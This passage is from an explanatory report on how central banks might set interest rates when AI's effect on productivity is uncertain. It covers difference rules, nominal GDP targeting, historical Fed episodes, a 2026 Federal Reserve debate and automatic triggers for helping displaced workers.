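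This is a stronger case for caution than Brainard's, which applied only to doubt about a policy's effect. The two differ because the bank here follows a simple rule and doesn't know how unreliable its estimates are, so it can't correct exactly for their errors.

### A rule that uses only changes

The difference rule in the last row of the table tells the bank how far to move its interest rate from where it already is:

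new rate = last quarter's rate + 0.35 × (inflation − target) − 5.96 × change in unemployment

If inflation is one percentage point above target and unemployment is steady, the bank raises its rate by 0.35 points every quarter until inflation comes down. If inflation is on target and unemployment rises by 0.1 points, the bank cuts its rate by 0.6 points.

Neither natural rate appears in the formula. Last quarter's interest rate takes the place of r* as the starting point. The natural rate of unemployment drops out because it hardly moves from one quarter to the next, so it cancels when the bank subtracts last quarter's gap from this quarter's:

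(unemployment now − natural rate) − (unemployment last quarter − natural rate) = change in unemployment

A bank that used this rule in the earlier example wouldn't have to notice that potential growth had slowed from 3% to 2%. When r* fell by a point, the existing interest rate would become too high and unemployment would start to rise. Two 0.1-point increases in unemployment would make the bank cut its rate by 1.2 points. It would find the new r* by trial and error.

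A version of the rule based on output growth would need an estimate of potential growth, which the bank would get wrong by one point. But the error would stay at one point instead of building up to four, because the bank wouldn't be comparing output with a level it projected years earlier.

Orphanides and Williams also simulated a gradual rise of 1.5 points in both natural rates, which the central bank is slow to recognise. Under Taylor's rule, inflation peaks 3 points above target. Under a more complicated rule designed for a bank with perfect estimates, it peaks almost 7 points above target and is still nearly 3 points too high after seven years. The difference rule doesn't prevent the initial rise in inflation, but it brings inflation back down much sooner. Orphanides and Williams suggest that mistakes of this kind contributed to the high inflation of the 1970s.

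The difference rule isn't quite the best in every column. A more flexible rule that also gives a small weight to the estimated unemployment gap has a loss of 1.40 with no errors or ordinary ones, and 1.71 with errors three times as large as ordinary. Leaving out the natural rates altogether therefore has only a small advantage unless the errors are unusually large, and most of the improvement comes from relying on them much less.

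### Objections to the difference rule

The rule's most serious weakness is that it relies on people's expectations. If people know the rule, they expect any increase in interest rates to last, so long-term rates rise too and spending responds quickly. Orphanides and Williams tried another model, in which people mostly extrapolate from the past. Even a difference rule tailored to that model had a loss of 5.13. A rule that relied on the bank's estimates had a loss of 2.53 with ordinary errors, and it did worse than the difference rule only when errors were three times as large.

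Williams (2004), in *Robust Estimation and Monetary Policy with Unobserved Structural Change*, then looked for a better rule for this kind of economy. The bank still did best to move its rate gradually and to respond less to the estimated unemployment gap than it would if it knew the natural rates. But it should not ignore the natural rates, because simple averages of past unemployment and real interest rates, with somewhat more weight on recent years, were good enough estimates of them.

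Janet Yellen, a former Federal Reserve governor and later its chair, discussed the 2002 paper when Orphanides and Williams presented it. She feared that a central bank using the difference rule could easily move its interest rate too far. Interest rates take many months to affect spending, so a bank that keeps raising its rate until it sees results may cause a recession. Yellen had watched colleagues reason this way in 1994 and found the Taylor rule a useful corrective because it gave them a rough idea of where to stop.

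Yellen also calculated that the difference rule would have pushed the Federal Reserve's rate into double digits by 1996, because unemployment was falling. She admitted that this was a bit unfair, since higher rates would have changed the course of the economy. But if a productivity boom lowers the natural rate of unemployment, a central bank following this rule will at first mistake the fall in unemployment for overheating and raise rates. It will lower them only when unemployment rises again or inflation drops below target.

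Yellen also thought the comparison favored the difference rule too much, because no real central bank would let inflation miss its target for years without revising its estimates. US inflation and unemployment between 1969 and 2000 were not much more variable than the model predicted under the difference rule, and far less variable than it predicted for an overconfident bank. This is a fair criticism of the largest losses in the table, but there is still reason for caution because a bank that revises its estimates can do so several years late.

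Jonathan Parker, the other discussant, thought the three models in the paper were too similar to show that the rule would work in the real world. He also believed economists could estimate the natural rates better. Young people change jobs more often, for example, so a country with many young workers has higher natural unemployment. An estimate based on unemployment among men aged 35 to 64 changed very little as later data came in. But a stable estimate can still be wrong, and a central bank could learn little from age structure about the effects of a new technology.

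More recent work at the Federal Reserve also favours keeping the unemployment gap in the rule. Erceg, Hebden and colleagues (2018), in *Some Implications of Uncertainty and Misperception for Monetary Policy*, tested rules in a small version of the Federal Reserve's main model, starting from the economic conditions of the time. They found that responding clearly to the gap usually helped even when the central bank measured it badly, and they called the usual advice to cut the gap's weight substantially "overstated".

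### When the public is also learning

In *Robust Monetary Policy with Imperfect Knowledge* (2007), Orphanides and Williams dropped the 2002 model's assumption that people understood the economy better than the central bank did. In their newer model, which uses data for 1981–2004, people forecast inflation, unemployment and interest rates from past data and update their forecasting method every quarter. After a burst of inflation, they expect more of it, which helps to keep inflation high.

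This makes overconfidence even more dangerous. A Taylor-type rule designed on the assumption that everyone has perfect knowledge has a loss of 44.8 when people are learning and the natural rates drift by ordinary amounts. The best Taylor-type rule for those conditions has a loss of 8.7, and the best difference rule has a loss of 7.6. (These losses are calculated with different weights from the 2002 figures.) If the natural rates are constant and the bank knows them, the Taylor-type rule is slightly better, with a loss of 6.4 compared with 6.7 for the difference rule.

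Orphanides and Williams then looked for one rule that would do well in 12 different cases, which varied how people form expectations and how much the natural rates drift. The result is close to a difference rule but keeps a small role for the bank's estimates:

new rate = 0.96 × last quarter's rate + 0.04 × (r* + inflation) + 0.69 × (inflation − target) − 0.75 × unemployment gap − 2.57 × change in unemployment

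Under this rule, a one-point error in r* initially changes the interest rate by only 0.04 points. If the bank misjudges natural unemployment by one point and never corrects the error, inflation settles 1.1 points from target, about half as far as under Taylor's rule. When people are learning and the natural rates drift, the rule's loss is within about 4% of the lowest loss that any rule of this form can achieve.

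This compromise addresses several of the objections. The bank still uses the unemployment gap, as Erceg and colleagues recommend, but it responds more strongly to inflation, which it can measure. The compromise looks like a better starting point than either Taylor's rule or a pure difference rule for a bank that doesn't know whether AI will speed up growth.

### Targeting nominal GDP

A central bank can also switch to nominal GDP targeting. Nominal GDP is the value of everything the economy produces at current prices, so its growth is roughly real growth plus inflation. The bank targets this sum instead of either part separately (Mark the Graph, an economics blog, 2026).

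Suppose the bank aims for nominal growth of 3.8% a year, the baseline growth rate plus 2% inflation. If it succeeds, inflation depends on which growth path the economy follows:

| Growth path | Real growth | Inflation | Change in prices over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 1.0% | 2.8% | +31% |
| Baseline | 1.8% | 2.0% | +21% |
| Boom | 2.8% | 1.0% | +10% |
| Surge | 5.0% | −1.1% | −11% |

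Supporters consider a nominal-growth target robust because the bank doesn't need to know how nominal growth will divide into real growth and inflation. If potential growth slows unnoticed from 3% to 2%, a bank with a 5% target gets 3% inflation instead of 2%. The error doesn't accumulate, whereas under the Taylor rule four years of an unnoticed slowdown pushed inflation towards 4% or even 6%.

The nominal GDP target may also make it easier to find the right interest rate. In the earlier formula linking interest rates to growth, with impatience at 1% and θ at 1, r* is 2.8% on the baseline path and 6% in a surge. A central bank that wants 2% inflation has to raise its rate from 4.8% to 8% when a surge begins. Under the nominal GDP target, inflation falls by about as much as r* rises, so the right rate stays close to 4.8%. If r* rises by 1.5 points for each point of growth, the bank has to raise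 its rate by about 1.6 points under the nominal GDP target, compared with 4.8 points under the 2% inflation target.

Borrowers also benefit, because nominal incomes become more predictable. If nominal GDP grows by 3.8% on every path, ordinary fixed-rate bonds protect the government's debt ratio as growth-linked bonds would, and the government does not have to persuade investors to buy an unfamiliar security.

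In *Less Than Zero* (1997), the economist George Selgin argued for letting prices fall when productivity rises. When a factory finds a cheaper way to make its product, the simplest outcome is for that product's price to fall. If the central bank insists on 2% inflation, it has to push up wages and other prices, although nothing has changed for the people who set them. Basil Halperin, who wrote about AI and interest rates with Chow and Mazlish, discusses the book's influence in *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview about whether inflation targeting suits an economy with rapid productivity gains.

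A simulation on The Market Monetarist (2024), another economics blog, suggests how an inflation target can go wrong. In the simulation, output grows faster than potential for a year or two after productivity growth speeds up, and inflation overshoots. The central bank then has to raise its rate above the new r* to get inflation back to 2%, which holds growth below potential for a fairly long time.

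### The case against a nominal GDP target

The bank still has to decide which interest rate will produce the nominal growth it wants. It could use a difference rule that raises the rate when nominal growth is above target and cuts it when growth is below. But how well such a rule works also depends on how people form expectations. Orphanides and Williams cite one earlier comparison in which Taylor-type rules beat some nominal income rules even when the bank mismeasured potential output. That comparison used a model where people form expectations mostly by looking back. In a more forward-looking model, rules based on output growth were more robust. No large central bank has adopted a nominal GDP target, so we can't settle the question from experience.

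Data revisions are a practical problem. Statisticians publish GDP only quarterly and may revise it for years, whereas consumer prices come out monthly and change little afterwards. Revisions matter most if the bank targets the level of nominal GDP. Under a growth target, the bank ignores past misses, as Fed Agenda explains, but under a level target it has to make up for them. If nominal GDP grows by 1.8% one year instead of 3.8%, the bank must aim for about 5.8% the next. If statisticians later revise GDP up by 1%, the bank has to slow spending to remove an excess nobody had noticed. The bank can reduce this problem by correcting misses slowly, and a 1% error is still smaller than the 4% error in potential output in the earlier example.

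Falling prices are a more serious concern in a surge. They increase the real burden of debts, which is harmless if borrowers' incomes still rise by 3.8% a year, but the target stabilises total income rather than pay. If workers' share of output fell from 55.5% to 40% over ten years, total pay would grow by only about 0.5% a year in money terms. Many workers would have to accept pay cuts, and some would struggle with mortgages taken out when their pay was rising faster. Because prices would be falling, the purchasing power of total pay would still grow, but fixed mortgage payments would stay the same.

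During stagnation, the target produces higher inflation just when real incomes are hardly growing. Inflation of 2.8% is not disastrous, but voters may blame the central bank for it. If people start to expect still higher inflation, as they might in the 2007 model, the bank will have to slow spending to convince them otherwise. A bank with a 2% inflation target could at least show voters that it had kept inflation at that rate.

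A legislature could limit both problems by setting the nominal target at 2% plus average real growth over the past ten years. If the economy moved from the baseline to stagnation, the target would gradually fall from 3.8% to 3.0%, and inflation would return to 2%. In a surge, the target would rise to 7%, which would end the fall in prices. The bank still wouldn't need a forecast, but borrowers would lose some of the certainty about money incomes that made the target attractive to them.

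## When central banks act on a productivity forecast

Central banks seldom follow a formula, so their officials have to judge how fast the economy can grow before inflation rises. In the 1970s the Federal Reserve kept assuming fast productivity growth after it had ended, and inflation eventually passed 14%. In the late 1990s its chairman, Alan Greenspan, bet on a productivity acceleration that the official figures did not yet show, and was largely right. The current chairman, Kevin Warsh, hopes that AI will bring another acceleration. Many of his colleagues want higher interest rates in the meantime because data centre construction is already pushing up prices.

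### Overestimating potential output in the 1970s

In the early 1970s, the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, published the official estimates of potential output. It assumed that unemployment could fall to about 4% without raising inflation, and that potential output was growing by about 4% a year. Both assumptions dated from the 1960s. Later estimates put the natural rate of unemployment in the mid-1970s at around 6%, and productivity growth slowed sharply after 1973.

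In *The Quest for Prosperity without Inflation* (2003), Athanasios Orphanides collected the estimates that policymakers had each quarter, whereas economists usually study past decisions with today's revised data. In early 1975, the estimates available at the time put output roughly 15% below potential, but later estimates put the shortfall nearer 5%. Under Taylor's rule, that ten-point error is enough to lower the interest rate by five percentage points.

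The Federal Reserve, then led by Arthur Burns, cut its interest rate from about 13% in mid-1974 to about 5% at the end of 1975. The rate averaged 5% in 1976, when consumer prices rose 5.8%, so the real interest rate was negative. Inflation fell at first as the effects of the 1973–74 oil shock faded, which seemed to confirm that the economy had plenty of room to grow. In January 1977 the Council raised its estimate of the unemployment rate at full employment to 4.9%, which was still about a percentage point too low. Inflation reached 9% by the end of 1978 and more than 14% in early 1980. Paul Volcker, who became chairman in 1979, eventually brought inflation down with interest rates of nearly 20%, and unemployment climbed to 10.8% in late 1982.

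Orphanides also calculated the interest rates that Taylor's rule would have given with the figures available at the time. For much of the decade, those rates were close to the actual ones. A central bank that followed this respected modern rule could therefore have made much the same mistake.

John Taylor disputed this. He argued that serious economists had stopped believing the Council's estimates by the early 1970s because politics had influenced them, and that a gap of 15% would have implied a slump on the scale of the 1930s. If Federal Reserve officials didn't believe the estimates either, the error in the estimates can't explain their decisions.

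Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler blamed the Federal Reserve's weak response to inflation. Their 2000 paper estimated that before 1979 the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by less than one point for each point of expected inflation, so the real rate fell as inflation rose. Orphanides made a similar estimate using the forecasts officials had at the time and found a response of more than one point. In his account, the Federal Reserve took inflation seriously but kept cutting rates to close an output gap that mostly did not exist.

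The most familiar explanation is oil, whose price roughly quadrupled in 1973–74 and more than doubled in 1979–80. These increases account for much of the timing of the two inflation peaks, but not for the start of the problem, since inflation was already about 6% in early 1970. Christina and David Romer stressed mistaken ideas about how the economy worked. In their account, Burns and others came to think that high unemployment did little to slow inflation, and looked to wage and price controls instead. White House tapes later revealed that President Nixon also pressed Burns for easy money before the 1972 election.

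These explanations are compatible, and nobody has cleanly separated their contributions to inflation. Overestimating potential output best explains why low interest rates looked safe for so long to people who said they wanted lower inflation. It is a weaker explanation of 1972, when the gap was smaller and the political pressure greater.

### Greenspan's judgement in the 1990s

In September 1996, the Federal Reserve's benchmark interest rate was 5.25%. Unemployment had fallen to 5.2%, below most estimates of the natural rate, and the Fed's staff expected inflation to rise. Official figures showed productivity growing by only about 1% a year, which gave little reason to expect otherwise.

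Greenspan thought the productivity figures had to be wrong, because they didn't fit with what companies were reporting about pay, prices and profits. These are connected by simple arithmetic:

price growth ≈ pay growth − productivity growth + growth in profit margins and other costs

If pay rises by 3.5% and productivity by 1%, labour costs per unit of output rise by 2.5%. Companies that raise prices by only 2% should then see their margins shrink. But margins were steady or widening, which implied productivity growth of at least 1.5%.

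Two Federal Reserve economists, Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman, split the business figures by type of company and found that productivity in unincorporated businesses, many of them in services, had apparently been falling for decades. It was hard to believe that these firms had become steadily less efficient while buying computers, so they were a likely place for the missing output. Greenspan also pointed to heavy orders for high-technology equipment, which suggested that companies were earning good returns on it, and to workers' fear of losing their jobs, which was holding back pay.

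Several of Greenspan's colleagues were unconvinced. Laurence Meyer, then a governor, recalls in *A Term at the Fed* (2004) that he and Janet Yellen went to see Greenspan before the September meeting to argue that rates would soon have to rise. Eight of the twelve regional Reserve Banks had asked to raise the rate at which they lend to banks. But only Gary Stern, president of the Minneapolis bank, voted for a rise.

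Their doubts were reasonable. Finding that statisticians had missed some output did not by itself show that the economy had room to grow, because actual and potential output would both be higher than thought, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Greenspan's argument worked only if productivity growth was speeding up while pay lagged behind it.

The Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by only a quarter of a point, in March 1997, before cutting it during the financial turmoil of autumn 1998. Unemployment fell below 4% in 2000. The fall since September 1996 was equivalent to jobs for nearly two million people. Core inflation, which excludes food and energy, stayed below 2% on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure. Statisticians later revised productivity growth for the period up substantially.

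Greenspan was also lucky. The dollar rose strongly from 1995 and the Asian financial crisis cut demand for raw materials, so imports became cheaper. Oil fell to about $11 a barrel in late 1998. Health insurance costs rose more slowly, and changes in how statisticians calculated consumer prices lowered measured inflation by a few tenths of a percentage point. In *The Fabulous Decade* (2001), Alan Blinder and Yellen attributed much of the low inflation to this luck.

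The end of this luck provided a rough test of whether faster productivity growth was also holding inflation down. Oil prices almost tripled between early 1999 and late 2000, while unemployment was at its lowest for 30 years, yet core inflation rose by only about half a percentage point. This suggests that productivity growth was doing much to restrain inflation by then. Without the cheap imports, Greenspan might well have had to raise rates in 1997 or 1998, before the revised figures showed that he was right about productivity.

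### Why a productivity boom can raise demand first

By 2000 Greenspan was citing the same productivity boom as a reason for higher rates. The Federal Reserve raised its policy rate six times between June 1999 and May 2000, from 4.75% to 6.5%. In February 2000 Greenspan told Congress that faster productivity growth tended to increase demand even more than supply, because share prices rose in anticipation of future profits and shareholders spent some of the gain.

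Companies also spend ahead of the gains. A company that expects AI to raise its output in five years has to order the chips, buildings and power lines now. Households can add to demand too, by spending more when their shares gain value. If the total value of shares rises by $10 trillion and shareholders spend three cents of each extra dollar per year, their annual spending goes up by $300 billion, about 1% of US GDP.

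To illustrate the timing, suppose that AI will eventually raise output by 3%, that people expect this from the start, and that the central bank leaves the real interest rate unchanged.

| Year | Extra spending, % of GDP | Extra capacity, % of GDP | Excess demand, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

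To keep inflation stable, a central bank has to raise its rate for about four years and can then bring it back down. If AI permanently raises the growth rate instead, the neutral interest rate (r*) would probably rise, and the bank would have to keep its rate higher even after the extra supply arrived.

The effect could be weaker or even reversed. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more. Part of the spending also goes on imported equipment, which uses foreign capacity, although that helps less when chips are scarce worldwide. And if the gains never come, investors will eventually stop building, demand will fall, and the bank will need to cut interest rates.

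### The Federal Reserve's debate in 2026

Warsh became chairman of the Federal Reserve in the spring of 2026. A few months before President Trump chose him, he had predicted in the *Wall Street Journal* that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force" (Levin, 2026, *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*). If he is right, the Fed could in principle let the economy grow faster without raising rates, and perhaps lower them.

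His speech in San Francisco on November 16 was more guarded. AI, which Warsh calls "super intelligence" under an order from Trump, might in his view speed up the discovery of new ideas and so keep growth well above its long-run average. But he added that productivity growth "hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside", according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). Warsh then described three scenarios that the Federal Reserve's staff had prepared:

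- AI raises productivity, workers and owners of capital share the gains, growth stays above its long-run average, and the economy remains close to full employment.
- Growth is also above average, but AI replaces some workers, who struggle to find new jobs, so unemployment rises above the level consistent with full employment.
- AI disappoints investors. Share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises by more. The economy later recovers, but without the productivity gains.

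Warsh called the Fed staff's AI contingencies "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts" and thought the most accurate scenario was probably one the staff had not drawn up (Pringle 2026, *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*).

In the second scenario, the Federal Reserve could repeat the error of the 1970s. Lower interest rates help people who lost their jobs to weak spending, but do much less for people whose skills no longer match the available jobs. If unemployment were 6%, officials would find it hard to tell how much came from each cause, and would be tempted to assume that the old natural rate still applied.

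The speech did not mention inflation, although it dominates the committee's discussions. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that many of Warsh's colleagues blame data centres for part of it. The builders' demand for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper has made consumer electronics more expensive, and in October smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record. AI companies want a specialised kind of memory chip, and making it takes up production capacity that would otherwise supply ordinary computers and phones. Levin reports that prices of personal computers and related equipment rose 9.7% in a year. He also quotes Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, who thinks AI is clearly affecting prices, though its effect on productivity is unclear.

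AI is only one cause of the inflation. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September report that staff attributed the rise in inflation over the year to August mostly to tariffs, conflict abroad that raised energy and other costs, and higher prices for technology goods. The direct effect of the technology goods is probably small. If they make up 1% of household spending, a 10% increase in their prices adds only 0.1 percentage points to inflation, which was 3.6% in August under the Bureau of Economic Analysis's new method.

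The case for higher rates therefore depends mainly on whether the pressure spreads. According to *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), several officials thought in October that it had already spread beyond the industries that supply data centres. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI investment accounted for about 65% of US growth over three quarters, though the share would be somewhat smaller after subtracting imported equipment.

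Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, has made the argument about r*. According to Rugaber, he thinks interest rates could rise over time even if inflation fell. The bond market shows some early signs of this. Between the July and September meetings, yields on Treasury bonds of two to ten years rose by about 0.35 percentage points. Market commentators attributed the rise partly to competition from companies borrowing to build AI infrastructure, and also to energy prices, strong economic data and uncertainty about the Treasury's purchases of its own bonds.

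In July the Fed's rate-setting committee left its rate unchanged, though three officials voted for a rise (Revell, 2026, *Fed dissenters warn inflation could become entrenched without monetary policy tightening now*). On September 16 it voted 12–0 to raise the rate by a quarter of a point, to a range of 3.75–4%, the first rise in three years (Rogers, 2026, *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision*).

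At the latest meeting, on October 28, the committee voted 10–2 to leave the rate there. Governor Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Cleveland Fed, wanted another quarter-point rise (Gioino 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*). In July, Cook had already called inflation too high but voted to hold the rate to give recent trends more time to play out (Campbell 2026, *Fed's Cook ready to hike rates 'if necessary'*). Hammack is among those who think inflation is becoming broader and more entrenched (Irwin 2026, *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*).

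Almost all officials at that meeting expected further increases to be appropriate. The next decision is due on December 9, and in mid-November traders put the chance of a quarter-point rise at about 96%. Governor Christopher Waller was leaning towards a quarter point but would consider half a point if inflation data were bad. Warsh has voted with the majority throughout and has repeatedly called inflation too high, so the disagreement so far is mostly about how much AI will reduce inflation over the next few years.

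### How strong Warsh's case is

The best argument for patience is that labour costs are rising slowly. Pay and benefits in private companies rose 3.3% in the year to June, while output per hour rose 2.2%, so labour costs per unit of output rose only about 1.1%. If that continued and other costs stopped rising so fast, inflation would fall to 2% or lower without a rise in unemployment. Most Federal Reserve officials also judged in October that pay growth was broadly consistent with the inflation target.

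In *Productivity Growth and the Phillips Curve* (2001), Laurence Ball and Robert Moffitt proposed a reason such a pattern could last. Workers judge a fair pay rise by the rises they are used to. When productivity growth speeds up, their demands take years to adjust, and in the meantime companies can hire more people without raising prices faster. After a slowdown, workers keep asking for raises that the economy can no longer support, which may have made the 1970s worse. If AI does speed up productivity growth, this lag could help Warsh for several years, as it helped Greenspan.

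The remaining inflation comes largely from costs that interest rates can do little about, such as those of oil and memory chips. New memory factories are due to open in 2027 and 2028, and long-term inflation expectations were still consistent with the 2% target in September. Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, argues in Lichtenberg's report that the Federal Reserve has little influence over AI demand, so offsetting it would mean near-recession for people with mortgages and small firms with loans. Rate rises could also delay the investment that is supposed to increase supply.

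Donovan may be overstating his point somewhat. Some data-centre companies depend heavily on borrowing, and Levin notes the yields on their debt surged in October. Warsh himself thought September's rise had made technology investors more selective.

A more serious difficulty is that the evidence Greenspan relied on is now missing. In 1996 prices were rising more slowly than pay and the official productivity figures implied they should, so something had to be holding them down. In 2026 core prices are rising by 3.2% a year, about 2 points faster than labour costs per unit of output. Tariffs, energy, chips and wider margins could explain the gap, but hidden productivity growth can't, because it would make the gap larger.

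Greenspan also started from a much higher real interest rate. The table uses the Federal Reserve's preferred measure of core inflation, with rounded figures for the two earlier dates.

| | 1976 | September 1996 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve's interest rate | 5.0% | 5.25% | 3.75–4% |
| Core inflation | About 6% | About 1.9% | 3.2% |
| Interest rate after subtracting core inflation | About −1% | About 3.4% | About 0.7% |
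| Unemployment | 7.7% | 5.2% | 4.1% |

When Greenspan declined to raise the rate, it was already high enough to restrain spending somewhat. Warsh has less protection if he is wrong. With r* at 2%, Taylor's rule would give a rate of 5.8% in September 2026 if output were at potential. The actual rate would fit the rule only if output were almost 4% below potential, which is hard to reconcile with unemployment of 4.1%. With r* at 1%, output would still have to be about 2% below potential.

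The rule's result depends heavily on the choice of inflation measure. Core CPI inflation was only 2.4% in August, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) for September 16. With that figure and r* at 1%, the rule gives 3.6%, slightly below the actual rate. An official who believed both numbers could reasonably wait. But Warsh does not seem to think policy is already restrictive. In the October 28 transcript, he says he is "unwilling and unable" to call financial conditions tight.

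Even if AI succeeded completely, it would support only part of Warsh's original argument, because of its effect on r*. If moving from the baseline path to the boom path raised r* by one point, inflation would have to fall by one point just to keep the right interest rate unchanged.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Both sides expect strong growth and heavy investment, so those won't settle the dispute. Faster growth in measured productivity is better evidence for Warsh, especially if it appears in industries that use AI as well as those that sell chips and computing. But a change in trend takes years to confirm, and the committee votes every few weeks.

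Prices and pay offer earlier clues. If Warsh is right, price rises will stay concentrated in electronics, energy and goods subject to tariffs, and will fade as new chip factories open. Labour costs per unit of output will also keep growing slowly while unemployment stays low. His colleagues' view would gain support if rents and the prices of haircuts and restaurant meals, which have little to do with data centres, rose faster too. Pay is harder to interpret, because a 4% rise would be harmless if productivity were growing by 2.5% but a bad sign if workers won it to recover purchasing power lost to inflation.

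If long-term real interest rates keep rising while spending stays strong and the Federal Reserve's own rate hardly moves, r* has probably risen, and a policy rate that looks neutral is stimulating the economy. If long-term real rates fall and companies cancel data-centre projects, that would suggest the third staff scenario, in which the right response is to cut rates.

The committee can also limit the damage from being wrong while it waits for this evidence. In Orphanides and Williams's tests, the rules that performed best when estimates were bad moved the interest rate gradually, in response to inflation and changes in unemployment. Under such rules, with inflation well above 2% and unemployment steady, the committee would keep raising the rate in small steps, and it could stop or reverse the increases if unemployment began to rise. Greenspan's success in 1996 is a weak argument against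 such increases, because core inflation was already about 2% when he was deciding whether to tighten.

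## Preparing help for workers before the outcome is known

If AI replaces workers who then struggle to find new jobs, as in one of the Federal Reserve staff's scenarios, lower interest rates will do little to help them. They will need income, retraining or a share of the profits from the machines that replaced them, and a central bank can't provide any of these. A legislature can set up programmes to provide them now, while unemployment is low and nobody knows how many jobs AI will eliminate, or wait until the losses appear.

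### The value of waiting

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained why a company can benefit from waiting to build a factory. If it builds today and demand turns out to be weak, it can't get its money back. If it waits a year, it can see how demand develops and still build. A factory can therefore be worth postponing even if it would be profitable on average, because building now gives up the chance to decide later.

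Suppose a national system of retraining and income support costs $100 billion to set up, and the government can't recover the money. The system is worth $250 billion if AI eliminates many jobs, which has a 40% chance, and $20 billion if it doesn't. The table uses these invented figures, in billions of dollars.

| Choice | Net benefit if many jobs go | Net benefit if few jobs go | Expected value |
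|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | 150 | −80 | 12 |
| Wait, if delay does no harm | 150 | 0 | 60 |
| Wait, if delay does $100 billion of harm | 50 | 0 | 20 |
| Spend $10 billion on a small version and expand it if needed | 150 | −10 | 54 |

Building the full program of help for workers now produces a net benefit on average, but waiting produces five times as much if delay does no harm. If delay does harm, building a small version now is better than either. The small version is better than waiting whenever the chance of large job losses is above 9%, so a legislator who puts that chance at 15% and another who puts it at 60% could vote for the same bill.

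Evidence from earlier job losses suggests that delaying help does a lot of harm. Dynan and colleagues cite research finding that long-serving male workers who lost their jobs had much higher death rates over the next year, and some of the effect was still visible two decades later. US regions hit by Chinese imports in the 2000s generally regained their jobs, but almost all of the new jobs went to newcomers. Those imports eliminated 1.5 to 2 million manufacturing jobs in seven years. In the milder of the two job-loss scenarios that Dynan and colleagues studied, AI keeps about 3 million people out of work at any given time.

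Waiting can also remove options. If the gains from AI go mostly to a small group of owners, those owners may become powerful enough to block the taxes or share purchases that a government was postponing until it had proof.

### Starting small

Dynan and colleagues suggest two kinds of insurance. Congress could start small programmes now, such as a modern version of Trade Adjustment Assistance (which helped workers who lost their jobs to imports) and modest public purchases of company shares, and expand them if necessary. Or it could pass laws that start such programmes automatically when unemployment, or capital's share of income, stays above a set level. They didn't estimate what this would cost if AI proved harmless, but think it might not be much, because trade and older technologies will keep displacing workers. In Harvard Griffin GSAS's interview *How AI Might Impact the Economy*, Dynan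 says people can support this preparation without agreeing on what AI will do or how large government should be.

The advice depends on whether a small programme can expand quickly. According to Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), many US states took months to carry out emergency benefit extensions in the pandemic because their computer systems were so old, and they made billions of dollars of improper payments. Replacing those systems is probably the safest first step, since every later expansion would depend on the new ones. A small programme also has to survive until the government needs it. Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse, so people who lost their jobs after June 2022 can't claim it.

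### What a trigger has to specify

A law that triggers help automatically must specify an indicator, a threshold, how long the indicator must meet it, the amount of help and when the help stops. The United States has had such a law since 1970. Its Extended Benefits program lengthens unemployment insurance, which normally pays about half of a worker's former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. The table shows the program's standard trigger and possible fixes, several of which come from *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization* by Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese.

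| Part of the trigger | Extended Benefits | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | People claiming regular benefits, as a share of insured jobs | Count everyone out of work |
| Threshold | 5%, and at least 20% above the average of the past two years | Drop the comparison with past years |
| Time | A 13-week average, then at least 13 weeks on or off | Use a shorter average |
| Size | 13 extra weeks, or 20 in some states | Add more weeks at 9% and 10% unemployment |
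| Switch-off | As soon as the starting conditions no longer hold | Stop at a lower level than the starting one |

The indicator caused the worst failure. Since Congress changed the count in 1980, it has left out anyone who has moved from regular benefits to an extension, so it can fall because people have been out of work for longer. In December 2020, Minnesota's official rate dropped to 4.80% and the extra benefits stopped, although the rate including people on extensions was 7.41% and rising. More than 25,000 people in the state were claiming the extra benefits in the final week. *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same thing happened in 33 states and territories, affecting over 300,000 people.

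The comparison with past years can end benefits while unemployment is still high. States can adopt a second trigger based on the total unemployment rate, which must be at least 6.5% and at least 10% higher than in one of the previous two years. Suppose unemployment jumps from 5% to 9% and stays there. Two years later, it would have to reach 9.9% to keep the benefits going. This is a serious fault in a country worried about lasting job losses, because the high unemployment they cause becomes the baseline for later comparisons.

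The trigger is also often late. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Unemployment Insurance in a Crisis* (2025) points out that a 13-week average responds slowly. In the recessions of 1990–91 and 2001, the national insured unemployment rate never exceeded 3.3%. Because states pay half the cost of Extended Benefits, no more than 11 had adopted the more sensitive trigger before the pandemic, except in 2009–13, when the federal government paid the full cost. Congress has therefore relied on emergency laws, but those of 1991 and 2002 took effect after the recessions had ended.

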